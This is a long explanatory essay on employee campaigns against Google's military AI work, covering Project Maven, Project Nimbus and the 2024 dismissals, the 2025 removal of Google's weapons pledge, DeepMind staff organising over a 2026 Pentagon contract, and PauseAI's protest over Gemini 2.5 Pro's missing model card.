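In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. People who picketed OpenAI have not got it to give up a military contract. Some Google employees later campaigned for years against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Google kept that contract, and in April 2024 it fired dozens of employees after a protest against it.

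### The drone-footage contract

Google signed the 18-month Maven contract in September 2017. The American military had a vast amount of video from its 1,100 drones and wanted software that would automatically label buildings and other objects in it. According to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon asked bidders to help analysts interpret this footage so that the military could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

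In April 2018, a Google spokesperson described the work more gently, saying that the technology flagged images "for human review" and was "intended to save lives". The two descriptions are compatible, since a person could review every flagged image and still use it to choose a target. Outsiders could not easily check either description. A year after the first reports, The Intercept (2019) was still asking what the project's "38 classes of objects" were.

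Google had not announced its Maven contract, which it held through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Many employees learned of it in late February 2018, when word spread inside the company, and the press reported it in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, then told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. But The Intercept (2018) reported that, in internal emails from the previous September, Google's business development staff expected revenue from military drone AI to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. The emails also described Maven as "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions, as VentureBeat (2018) noted. This was probably JEDI, a Pentagon contract that Google hoped to win.

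### The letter and the resignations

Employees wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They wanted him to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (AI Business, 2018).

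Reports give different numbers of signatures because they date from different points in 2018. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported more than 3,100 signatures on 4 April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. Gizmodo (2018) reported nearly 4,000 by mid-May, and a Bloomberg report published in Fortune as *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) gave a total of more than 4,000 at the start of June.

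The reports disagree more about how many employees resigned. Gizmodo, which spoke to several of those leaving, reported about a dozen, The Intercept "nearly a dozen", and Bloomberg "at least a dozen". *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported "dozens", which appears to be a mistake given the other three reports.

Some of the employees who left thought that humans, not algorithms, should do work that could lead to someone's death, and others wanted Google to stay out of military work altogether. Several complained that executives had become more secretive and listened less. One felt they could no longer in good faith recommend Google to job seekers, which roughly matched the letter's warning.

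Google responded that it was only providing open-source software, which the Pentagon could go on using without Google's help. If so, a withdrawal would have made little difference to the drones. But Google was also giving the Pentagon technical assistance, and the Pentagon presumably would not have paid for help it could easily do without.

Google Cloud chief executive Diane Greene defended Project Maven to employees at a company meeting and later hosted several sessions with speakers on both sides. Outside Google, more than 700 academics signed a letter demanding that the company end the contract, and the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking IBM and Amazon to refuse Pentagon work too.

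### What Google conceded

On Friday 1 June 2018, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract run out the following March and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". According to Gizmodo's sources, as relayed in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018), she said Google would not choose to pursue Maven now because the backlash had been terrible for the company. Companies rarely admit that a protest changed their minds, so her remark is unusually good evidence that the protest influenced Google's decision.

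The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google worked on it for another nine months. Google also made no promise that day to turn down other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI.

Google's connection with Maven did not end completely. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president for global affairs. He wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Walker stressed that this was "basic compute service", meaning rented processing power without Google's AI tools. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. The arrangement met the demands of employees who objected to building the software, but not of those who wanted Google to stop supporting the project entirely.

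### The weapons pledge and its limits

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, along with any other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. Google also ruled out technologies used for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".

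In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with governments and armed forces "in many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also said it would "actively look for" more ways to help. An army could therefore remain a Google customer for most of its work. The employees had asked for a ban on warfare technology, but Google's ban on weapons was narrower. Suchman later identified the same gap in OpenAI's revised usage policy.

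The weapons clause was also hard to apply to Project Maven, which had prompted it. Software that labels objects in video doesn't injure anyone, and its principal purpose could be to save analysts time. Yet if the military uses the labels to aim bombs, the software could be said to "directly facilitate" injury. Google did not say which reading was correct, so the pledge did not clearly rule out a similar project. The surveillance clause was also unclear, because governments disagree about which norms are internationally accepted.

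Another part of the principles favoured cloud contracts. When judging a possible use, Google would consider whether it was supplying general-purpose tools or building something specially for the customer. A company that rents out computers usually supplies general-purpose tools, and it may know little about what its customers run on them.

The pledge was vague, as Kelleher's headline said, but it was more useful to protesters than a decision about one expiring contract because it gave them a public standard to cite in later disputes. Google kept the pledge until February 2025.

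### Project Nimbus and the Israeli military

In April 2021, Google and Amazon won the Nimbus contract, worth about $1.2 billion over several years. According to IsraelValley's *« Project Nimbus ». Google et Amazon ont signé un contrat* (2026), the details remained secret. Most of the public argument has therefore been about Google's description of the contract and about leaked documents.

In a statement that ThePrint carried from Reuters, Google says Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified work, or at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". A contract aimed mainly at civilian ministries can still allow an army to use it, and Google's wording may not cover much of the military work that doesn't involve weapons or intelligence. Swissinfo's *Google’s business dealings with Israel* lists the military among the customers that Google and Amazon supply under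 the contract.

Gaby Portnoy, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said Nimbus had directly helped in combat and that extraordinary things had happened in the fighting because of it. Euronews' *حدثت أمور مدهشة".. تقارير تزعم أن غوغل زودت الجيش الإسرائيلي بأحدث تقنيات* (2025) reported that he declined to elaborate. He did not separate Google's role from Amazon's, and he had an obvious interest in praising a government project, but his account is hard to reconcile with the impression Google's statement gives.

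Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools* summarises details of internal Google documents that The Washington Post published in January 2025. Soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an employee in the cloud division passed on requests from Israel's Defence Ministry for more access to Vertex, Google's service for building AI applications. The employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon. Another request, in November 2024, was for access to Gemini for the Israeli army, which wanted to build its own AI assistant for processing documents and audio.

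A former Google employee made a more specific allegation in an August 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google's support staff in July 2024 to help make Gemini more reliable at spotting drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video, and the staff made suggestions and ran tests. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that, according to the complaint, works for the army. The Washington Post reported the allegation in February 2026, and LiFO's *Η Google φέρεται να βοήθησε Ισραηλινό στρατιωτικό με AI για ανάλυση εικόνων* summarises it.

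If the allegation is true, Google staff were helping with something very similar to Maven six years after Google gave up Maven, while its weapons pledge was still in force. Google denies breaking its rules. It says its staff answered a general question as they would for any customer, and that the customer's account spent less than a few hundred dollars a month, too little for any significant use of AI. The low spending is decent evidence against large-scale use, but it does not show what the customer was testing or whether the pledge allowed it.

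The former employee's complaint also accused Google of misleading investors, because the company had referred to its AI Principles in filings with the regulator. The pledge itself had no legal force, but the filings could have made it part of a securities case. LiFO does not report any action by the regulator.

These disclosures are good evidence that the Israeli military wanted Google's AI and that Google employees tried to provide it. They give less support to the claim by the workers Google fired in 2024 that the technology was, in the words of an Associated Press report, "being lethally deployed" in Gaza. No public document shows Google's tools choosing someone to kill, and the Israeli army itself developed Habsora, the AI system it used to propose targets.

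### The sit-ins and the dismissals

By early 2024 No Tech for Apartheid had at least 40 members at Google, according to a TIME report that Quartz cited. The members wanted Google to leave Nimbus altogether. One of them, 23-year-old software engineer Eddie Hatfield, interrupted a company conference by shouting that he refused "to build technology that powers genocide, apartheid, or surveillance". Google fired him soon after, and two other employees said they had left over the contract.

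On Tuesday 16 April 2024, employees sat in at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, while others protested in Seattle. Alba and Love (2024) reported that the sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours. The Verge's *Google has fired another 20 employees since the internal protest* reported that they lasted eight hours and that police then arrested nine employees. Google fired 28 people the next evening.

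Google fired about 20 more workers within a week. The total of "over 50" repeated in many later reports came from Jane Chung, a spokesperson for No Tech for Apartheid. Quartz's *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint*, an Associated Press story from the end of April, put the number of workers in the legal complaint at about 50, but that included people whom Google had only placed on leave. The exact number of dismissals is therefore less certain than the headlines imply.

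Google's explanation that it fired people for disruption has some merit, since few employers would tolerate a day-long occupation of their offices. But Chung said that the later dismissals included "non-participating bystanders", and if she is right, disruption cannot explain all of them. Zelda Montes, one of those arrested, said that Google was "attempting to instill fear in employees". Whatever Google intended, firing so many people within days must have made others more hesitant to protest.

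### The complaint to the labour board

The fired workers filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects employees' right to organise. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they wanted their jobs back, back pay, and a promise from Google to respect their rights. The case docket, the NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), shows that they filed the charge on 29 April 2024. In May 2026, the docket still listed the case as open and included no document except the original charge, although the board warns that the document list is incomplete.

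The workers' main difficulty is that American labour law protects protests at work only when employees act together for "mutual aid or protection", which roughly means improving their own situation as employees. The workers describe their sit-ins as "peaceful, non-disruptive" and connected to their working conditions. Google can reply that they were trying to change which customers it serves.

The board's lawyers accepted an argument of that kind in a similar case. In 2024 Microsoft fired two employees who had held a protest on its Redmond campus against its cloud contracts with Israel. Their campaign had grown out of No Tech for Apartheid. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), a memo dated 10 July, concluded that the dismissals were lawful because the protest was meant to change Microsoft's dealings with Israel and raise money for Gaza. The campaign's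 petition also demanded safety for Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied staff, but the invitation to the protest led to that petition only through another link, which the lawyers thought was too indirect.

The employee's side also argued that Microsoft's ties to Israel could damage its reputation, then its profits, and eventually its employees' pay. The lawyers thought this connection was too remote as well. The Maven letter had made a similar argument about Google's brand, so its signatories would probably have had no more legal protection than the people who sat in over Nimbus. None of the reports from 2018 mentions Google firing anyone over Maven. If Google held back, it was management's choice, and the law seems to have had little influence on it.

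The memo does not decide the Google case. Hugh Murray, who chairs the labour practice at the law firm McCarter, said that such disputes depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could disagree. The fired Google workers may have better evidence that their protest was linked to their own working conditions, but their conduct may also be a bigger problem because they occupied offices. In September 2026 the board's Republican majority dropped tests that had given workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

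Even a victory for the workers would cost Google little. The board can order a company to take workers back and pay their lost wages, but it cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years, as Fortune (2021) explained in its coverage of an earlier dispute at Google. In that dispute, engineers said Google had fired them in late 2019 for organising, and the company settled with the last of them in March 2022. One of them, Kathryn Spiers, said Google could dismiss anyone as long as it was prepared for a legal battle, and that there was "no real recourse" (Masmoudi, 2022).

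### Why Google gave way over Maven and not over Nimbus

Contract size probably helps explain why Google gave up Maven but kept Nimbus, though much less than the headline figures suggest. Maven was worth $15 million at the start and Nimbus $1.2 billion, but Google expected Maven to grow. Its sales team hoped for $250 million a year, which would have added up to $600 million in less than two and a half years. Google's share of Nimbus would be the same amount if it and Amazon split the contract equally. Hoped-for revenue is worth less than a signed contract, though, and Google could drop Maven without withdrawing from JEDI.

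The timing of the contracts seems more important. Maven was due to end within a year, and Google only had to decline the next contract. It never canceled the existing one, though more than 4,000 employees had asked it to. No Tech for Apartheid wanted Google to cancel the Nimbus contract with years still to run. Google refused both campaigns' demand for immediate cancellation.

The Maven campaign was also far larger. Google fired 50 people over Nimbus and carried on, but it could hardly have fired the 4,000 who signed the Maven letter, and the dozens of senior engineers among them would have been especially hard to replace. The 2021 letter against Nimbus drew only hundreds of signatures from Google and Amazon together. Only about a dozen employees resigned over Maven, which can't have disrupted Google's work much. Management may have worried more about recruiting and the press. Fei-Fei Li,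 then a leading AI scientist at Google Cloud, was worried about the press before the story broke. Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) quotes an email in which she feared the media would decide Google was "secretly building AI weapons".

The sit-ins gave Google a reason to fire people that a letter would not have, but they explain the campaign's failure less well. The Nimbus campaigners had begun with a letter, and in a statement after the first dismissals No Tech for Apartheid said that in three years it had "yet to hear from a single executive about our concerns". A few months later, more than 100 employees, including managers and members of an internal human rights group, emailed the company to request a review of Nimbus. Google reportedly ignored them too. Since these quieter appeals failed, it seems unlikely that more patience would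 have worked.

The labour market had turned against employees as well. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies now thought AI might replace engineers (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). An anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind made a similar point. Both were speaking in 2026, and the threat of being replaced by AI must have been weaker in April 2024. Layoffs also cannot explain why executives had already ignored the campaign in 2021, when skilled engineers were still in a strong position.

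Laura Nolan's other explanation fits the dates better. She said that Google had learned from Maven to restrict communication between employees, and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Fortune (2019) reported much of this as it was happening. By the end of 2019, before Nimbus, executives had ended the weekly meetings at which staff could question them, restricted access to internal documents and discouraged political discussion in the office. Thousands of employees could easily find and read the 2018 letter, but the Nimbus campaigners had to recruit in a much more closed company.

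Google's leaders had also become more comfortable with military customers. In 2018 they had little military business, and Greene treated the backlash as a good reason not to take on more. By 2026 Google was telling staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the American armed forces. That spring close to 600 employees signed a letter against a classified Pentagon contract, and Google went ahead with it. Neither sit-ins nor the politics of Israel can explain that decision, so it is more likely that management's change of view was also a cause of the Nimbus protests' failure.

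Microsoft's experience suggests that the Nimbus campaigners might have achieved more with a smaller demand. Microsoft had also fired protesters, but in September 2025 it cut off some services to Israel's Defence Ministry after finding evidence that the ministry had used its cloud to surveil civilians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Kıbrıs Manşet's *Eski çalışanı, Google'ı İsrailli bir şirkete destek vererek yapay zeka ilkelerinin ihlaliyle*. It could do this without ending its whole relationship with Israel. Google's employees had no comparable evidence to show the public in April 2024. The support request about aerial video arrived three months after the sit-ins, and the public did not learn of it until 2026. By then, Google had deleted the pledge it might have broken.

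## DeepMind staff and Google's dropped weapons pledge

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014, it reportedly agreed that armed forces would never use the laboratory's technology. Google made a narrower promise to the public in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, and deleted it in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. DeepMind employees objected to military work both before and after the deletion, but afterwards they could no longer base their argument on a Google rule against weapons.

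### The reported condition of the sale

Early reports of DeepMind's sale to Google focused on an ethics board. Efrati (2014) mentioned it in the headline, *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* called the board a reported condition of the deal, but did not say who would sit on it or when anyone would consult it.

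The evidence for the ban on military use comes from later accounts, including interviews with DeepMind's founders. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 commentary, treats the ban as fact. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, also does so in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), calling it an "explicit promise". The founders were in a position to know, so Google probably agreed to something like it. But neither company has published the sale agreement, and outsiders can't tell whether the ban was binding, what counted as military use or how long it was meant to last.

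The ethics board did not help with this. The Guardian asked about the board several times and got one answer on the record, in January 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said that the board had met but was internal and discussed confidential matters. The founders would also have struggled to enforce even a binding term, because after the sale they worked for Google, which had made them the promise. Turner recounts that Hassabis later sought a separate legal structure for DeepMind, with a semi-independent board, and that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused.

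In 2018 the staff gained two public documents to quote. One was Google's AI Principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue. Turner credits the principles with leading Google to drop its bid that year for JEDI, the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract. The other was a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, whose signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, while Hassabis, the other co-founders and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed personally. The pledge covered far less than the principles because it concerned only weapons that kill without a human decision, but Google could not reword it.

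### The letter of May 2024

On 16 May 2024, a month after the sit-ins over Project Nimbus, DeepMind employees wrote a letter to their leaders. Nearly 200 people, about 5 per cent of the staff, signed it. TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* made the letter public that August.

The letter was polite and relied heavily on Google's own rules. TipRanks' *Google DeepMind workers urge company to drop military contracts, TIME reports* quotes the letter's claim that military involvement "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles". The signatories wanted Google to uphold those principles and wrote, "We believe leadership shares our concerns." They asked management to investigate whether armies and weapons makers were using Google's cloud, cut off any military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a governance body to prevent such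 use in future.

The letter's accusation went too far because it objected to "any involvement" with armed forces, though Google had said openly in its AI Principles that it would keep working with them in many areas. The request for an investigation was much better justified. Employees could not prove that anyone had broken the rules because they could not see what cloud customers were doing, but Google could check.

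At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, responded that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service bound its cloud customers. A Google spokesperson told TIME that the company followed its AI Principles. By August, according to TIME's sources, Google had granted none of the requests. About eight months after the meeting, Google removed the weapons pledge that its leaders had asked staff to rely on.

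### What Google removed

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new AI Principles in a blog post. The new version dropped a section headed "Applications we will not pursue", which had ruled out weapons meant to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google now promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will weigh a project's likely benefits against its foreseeable risks. "The benefits have to substantially outweigh the risks of harm," Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

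The old list was ambiguous in places, as Project Maven had shown, but it named kinds of use that Google ruled out. Someone with evidence that Google had built a weapon could say that Google had broken its pledge. Under the new test, the same person would have to show that Google had misjudged whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and Google makes that judgment itself. Turner seems right that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it" in most cases, though a flagrant breach of international law would still violate the new text.

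Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". According to Turner, he was still telling employees in 2026 that the principles had not changed. On his last day at work, Turner pointed out that Hassabis had himself removed the prohibitions. Hassabis may be right about his intentions, but staff could not check them as they had been able to check the text of the principles.

IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, complained that Google had dropped the commitment without asking its employees or the public.

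### The case for working with democratic governments

In their post, Hassabis and Manyika cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together, including on national security.

This argument has considerable merit. The 2018 pledge would probably have stopped Google from helping Ukrainian gunners aim at an invading army, because such software is meant to injure people. Someone who thinks Ukraine is right to fight and its allies are right to arm it has little reason to admire a company for refusing. Elected governments, unlike Google, also answer to voters for how they use force. A refusal wouldn't keep AI out of the armed forces either, since other companies sell it. Turner accepts that if Google had insisted on his terms, the Pentagon would have rejected them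 and xAI would still have supplied its models.

He replies that Google could have helped democracies without dropping every limit. He drafted contract terms that allowed missile defence but ruled out untargeted profiling of civilians and autonomous targeting without human control. This seems to be the best answer to Hassabis and Manyika, because their argument supports narrowing the weapons ban but not removing it entirely.

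Their argument also does little to explain the loss of the surveillance clause. The clause ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, which a democracy should not need in order to compete with China. Google could say that any fixed list goes out of date and that case-by-case review is more flexible. Its reviews do sometimes stop projects. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a military drone contract in 2026, apparently after an ethics review. But Google can review a project properly only if it knows what the project is, and a contract for "any lawful" use does not specify that.

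### Arguing for a rule that no longer existed

In July 2024, the Israeli army allegedly asked Google for help with aerial video. A former employee could complain that helping broke the AI Principles, and Google had to answer that it did not. If the request had come a year later, after Google dropped its weapons pledge, the same employee could still have called the help wrong or dangerous, but would have had no weapons clause to cite.

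The deletion also gave the staff a new grievance and helped them organise. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and that at least five people had resigned. They were unhappy about the lost pledge and about Google's work for Israel. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the campaign to Google's abandonment of its commitments in 2025.

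By May 2026, the staff who wanted a union were demanding that Google end the use of its AI by Israel and the American military, restore its old commitment on weapons and surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*).

If Google only restored the old commitment, it could delete it again. The ethics body would make that harder, at least if Google could not quietly overrule or dissolve it. The right to refuse looks like the easiest demand to grant, because Google could keep its military contracts and assign them to willing staff. But it might not help DeepMind's researchers much. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* notes that they belong to the combined team that develops Gemini, Google's main family of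 AI models, and the Pentagon uses Gemini. General improvements to Gemini also benefit the Pentagon, so a researcher who wanted to avoid contributing would have to stop working on it.

The organisers kept appealing to Google's own standards. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* reports that John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for tech workers, told WIRED the union drive was about "holding Google to its own ethical standards". An anonymous employee quoted in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* hoped the union would help Google's leaders "grow a spine" and stand up for the values they had preached for two decades. Both remarks are effective, but they accuse Google of inconsistency over time, which is a weaker charge than breaking a rule in force. A company may change its mind if it has a good reason,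 and Google had given a reason, so the staff had to argue about whether it was good enough.

Some of them based their objections on the harm itself. One employee told Computer Weekly that Google's leaders had repeatedly described the Israeli military's use of its AI as merely administrative. The employee argued that even administrative help made Israel's actions in Gaza, which the employee called genocide, "cheaper, faster and more efficient". That argument does not depend on Google having made a promise, but it persuades only people who share the employee's view of the war.

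### An attempt to stop the Pentagon deal

In February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of its models, Turner learned from press reports that Google was close to a similar agreement for classified work. Google already supplied the Pentagon with AI for unclassified work. IBTimes UK reports that GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel, had run on Gemini since December.

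Turner decided against the usual forms of protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about its contracts with immigration authorities, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand sit-ins and strikes. He also doubted that Google would mind losing a hundred research engineers. He reasoned that a few people in AI are very hard to replace, so if one of them threatened to leave, it might achieve more. He chose Dean, who co-led Gemini and had publicly criticised mass surveillance.

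Turner also chose Dean because Dean had signed the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge. Google's principles no longer prohibited anything specific, but Dean's signature was still on the pledge. Turner reasoned that someone who had promised not to support autonomous weapons would have to leave Google if it sold its AI without a ban on them.

Turner first posted in an internal discussion channel that the industry should "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately about a petition to Dean. The petition gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two, by Turner's count, while Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports over 100. Hundreds of Google employees also signed the joint letter with OpenAI staff around this time. In March, Dean signed the legal brief in support of Anthropic, along with 18 people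 from Google DeepMind, eight of whom Turner had recruited.

The brief made Google look like a riskier supplier to some Pentagon officials, although the effect did not last. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google, which had withdrawn from Maven after its employees protested. The new signatures reminded them of that withdrawal.

Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It called for a seven-person review body, with two members from Google's cloud division, that would advise on sensitive contracts and could delay each one by at most ten days. Google's leaders could overrule it, but an annual report to AI staff would disclose that they had. Turner wanted to prevent anyone from quietly weakening the new rules, as he thought Google had done with the principles. He raised the idea with Dean over lunch on 17 March. Two weeks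 later he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Turner says they never did.

According to Turner, Hassabis distrusted this sort of board because he expected it to fail when seriously tested, and he preferred to rely on personal trust and having a say in decisions. The collapse of OpenAI's board in 2023 gives some support to that view. Turner answered that executives face the same test, with less transparency and a financial stake in the company.

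All this is Turner's account, written after he had lost the argument. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because otherwise the contract would have contained at least one binding limit. He may be right, but Google might also have signed despite such a threat. Dean had left Google by August 2026. Turner praised him for honouring his pledge, but noted that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon.

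### What Google signed

Google signed the classified agreement on 27 April 2026 and told Business Insider that it was an amendment to an existing contract. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that such deals with the main laboratories were worth up to $200 million each. That is a small sum for Google, so the company probably cared more about its wider relationship with the government than about the money.

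The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It states that without "appropriate human oversight and control", the Pentagon "should not" use the AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Some reports described this as a ban, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had also analysed OpenAI's contract, wrote on X that "should not", unlike "shall not", places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Another clause denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions.

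Bullock also thought the contract appeared to require Google to remove technical safeguards that interfered with a lawful purpose. OpenAI had relied on such safeguards to defend its own contract. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Turner called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google's terms seem weaker than OpenAI's amended ones, based on the published wording.

The agreement might not have violated the 2018 pledge even if the pledge had still been in force. Google could have argued that Gemini is a general-purpose model and that the company was not designing a weapon. With the pledge gone, Google did not have to make this argument, which would have been awkward because the contract mentions target selection as a possible use.

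### The staff letter and Google's reply

Just before Google signed, more than 600 employees urged Pichai in a letter to refuse. Over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed the letter openly. According to IBTimes UK, the employees argued that the "only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with serious harm was to reject all classified work.

The May 2024 letter had asked Google to investigate and then apply its rules. The new letter asked Google to refuse all classified work. A practical reason for this is that Google's staff could hardly monitor what the Pentagon did on a classified network, so they could not have enforced a narrower rule there. Still, the demand also ruled out harmless classified work. Turner thought it set the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

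Google did not tell its employees about the agreement. Transformer reports that they learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. That day's internal newsletter included a note from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, supporting the industry's "consensus" on lawful use, but the note did not mention a deal. According to Turner and another DeepMind researcher, senior managers had spent weeks assuring staff that Google would not agree to such terms.

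Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told Bloomberg that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. Google said publicly that it was "proud" to support national security, as Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* reports.

### Resignations and a sick-out

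Few people are known to have left over the agreement. Turner resigned without another job to go to. The only other departure he knew of was that of René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass". Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that Mayrhofer thought his decision had become "unavoidable".

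Liguori stopped work in a personal protest the day after the agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned that October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, and began to doubt her employer when she learned about Project Nimbus. In a farewell letter, she told her colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would benefit society overall. She objected to the race to build general-purpose AI, so restoring the weapons pledge would not have answered her objection.

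Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company is now looking to amend such clauses, including those in existing contracts. That would be a useful concession to staff, because people who know about military projects could speak more freely after they leave.

### The union ballot

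The CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google on 5 May 2026 to recognise them as the representatives of about 1,000 DeepMind staff in London. The CWU said 98 per cent of its members there had voted in favour. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements can be true, because only existing CWU members voted. The result is therefore weak evidence of support across the whole office.

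Google declined two weeks later but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. In November it let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces, so the decision is weak evidence that Google had become friendlier to unions.

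On 1 December, Steinhorn reported that a ballot of 1,200 London employees had not yet taken place, and that the organisers hoped more than half would vote. Two organisers told her that management had been reluctant to oppose the union too strongly since Liguori's revelations. However, Steinhorn is sympathetic to the campaign, and the organisers may be inclined to see progress.

Even if the unions win recognition, they may not be able to make Google negotiate about weapons. Google argues that they could bargain only over matters like hours and holiday pay. The British government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* largely supports Google's position, since it describes the legal route to recognition as covering "pay, hours and holidays". The unions ask for recognition on exactly those terms in Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*.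 Google could choose to discuss military contracts or a right to refuse projects, but recognition under this procedure would not force it to.

A union could still make it easier for staff to act together. In May the campaigners said DeepMind employees around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford a strike by the people who maintain their models, but did not say one was close. DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, and the company has made no layoffs for years, so they are probably in a stronger position than most Google employees. But they would have to hold back work on Gemini, and the protests so far have not shown how many are willing to do that.

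## PauseAI's 2025 campaign over Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable AI model, without a model card. A model card is the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. Google had promised to be open about such testing in the Seoul commitments of May 2024. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June and published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians in August. By then Google had published a good deal about the model's safety but had not named the outsiders who tested it.

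### The release and the late reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available on 25 March, labelling it "experimental". It advertised the model's lead over competitors but published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that more safety information was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

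The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave TechCrunch a fuller explanation. According to TIME, she said there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and improved them, and would publish the model card when the model went into production. She added that Google had already run the safety tests.

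The release does not seem to have been limited. Days before Doshi spoke, Google had made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. It wrote on X that it wanted to get "our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

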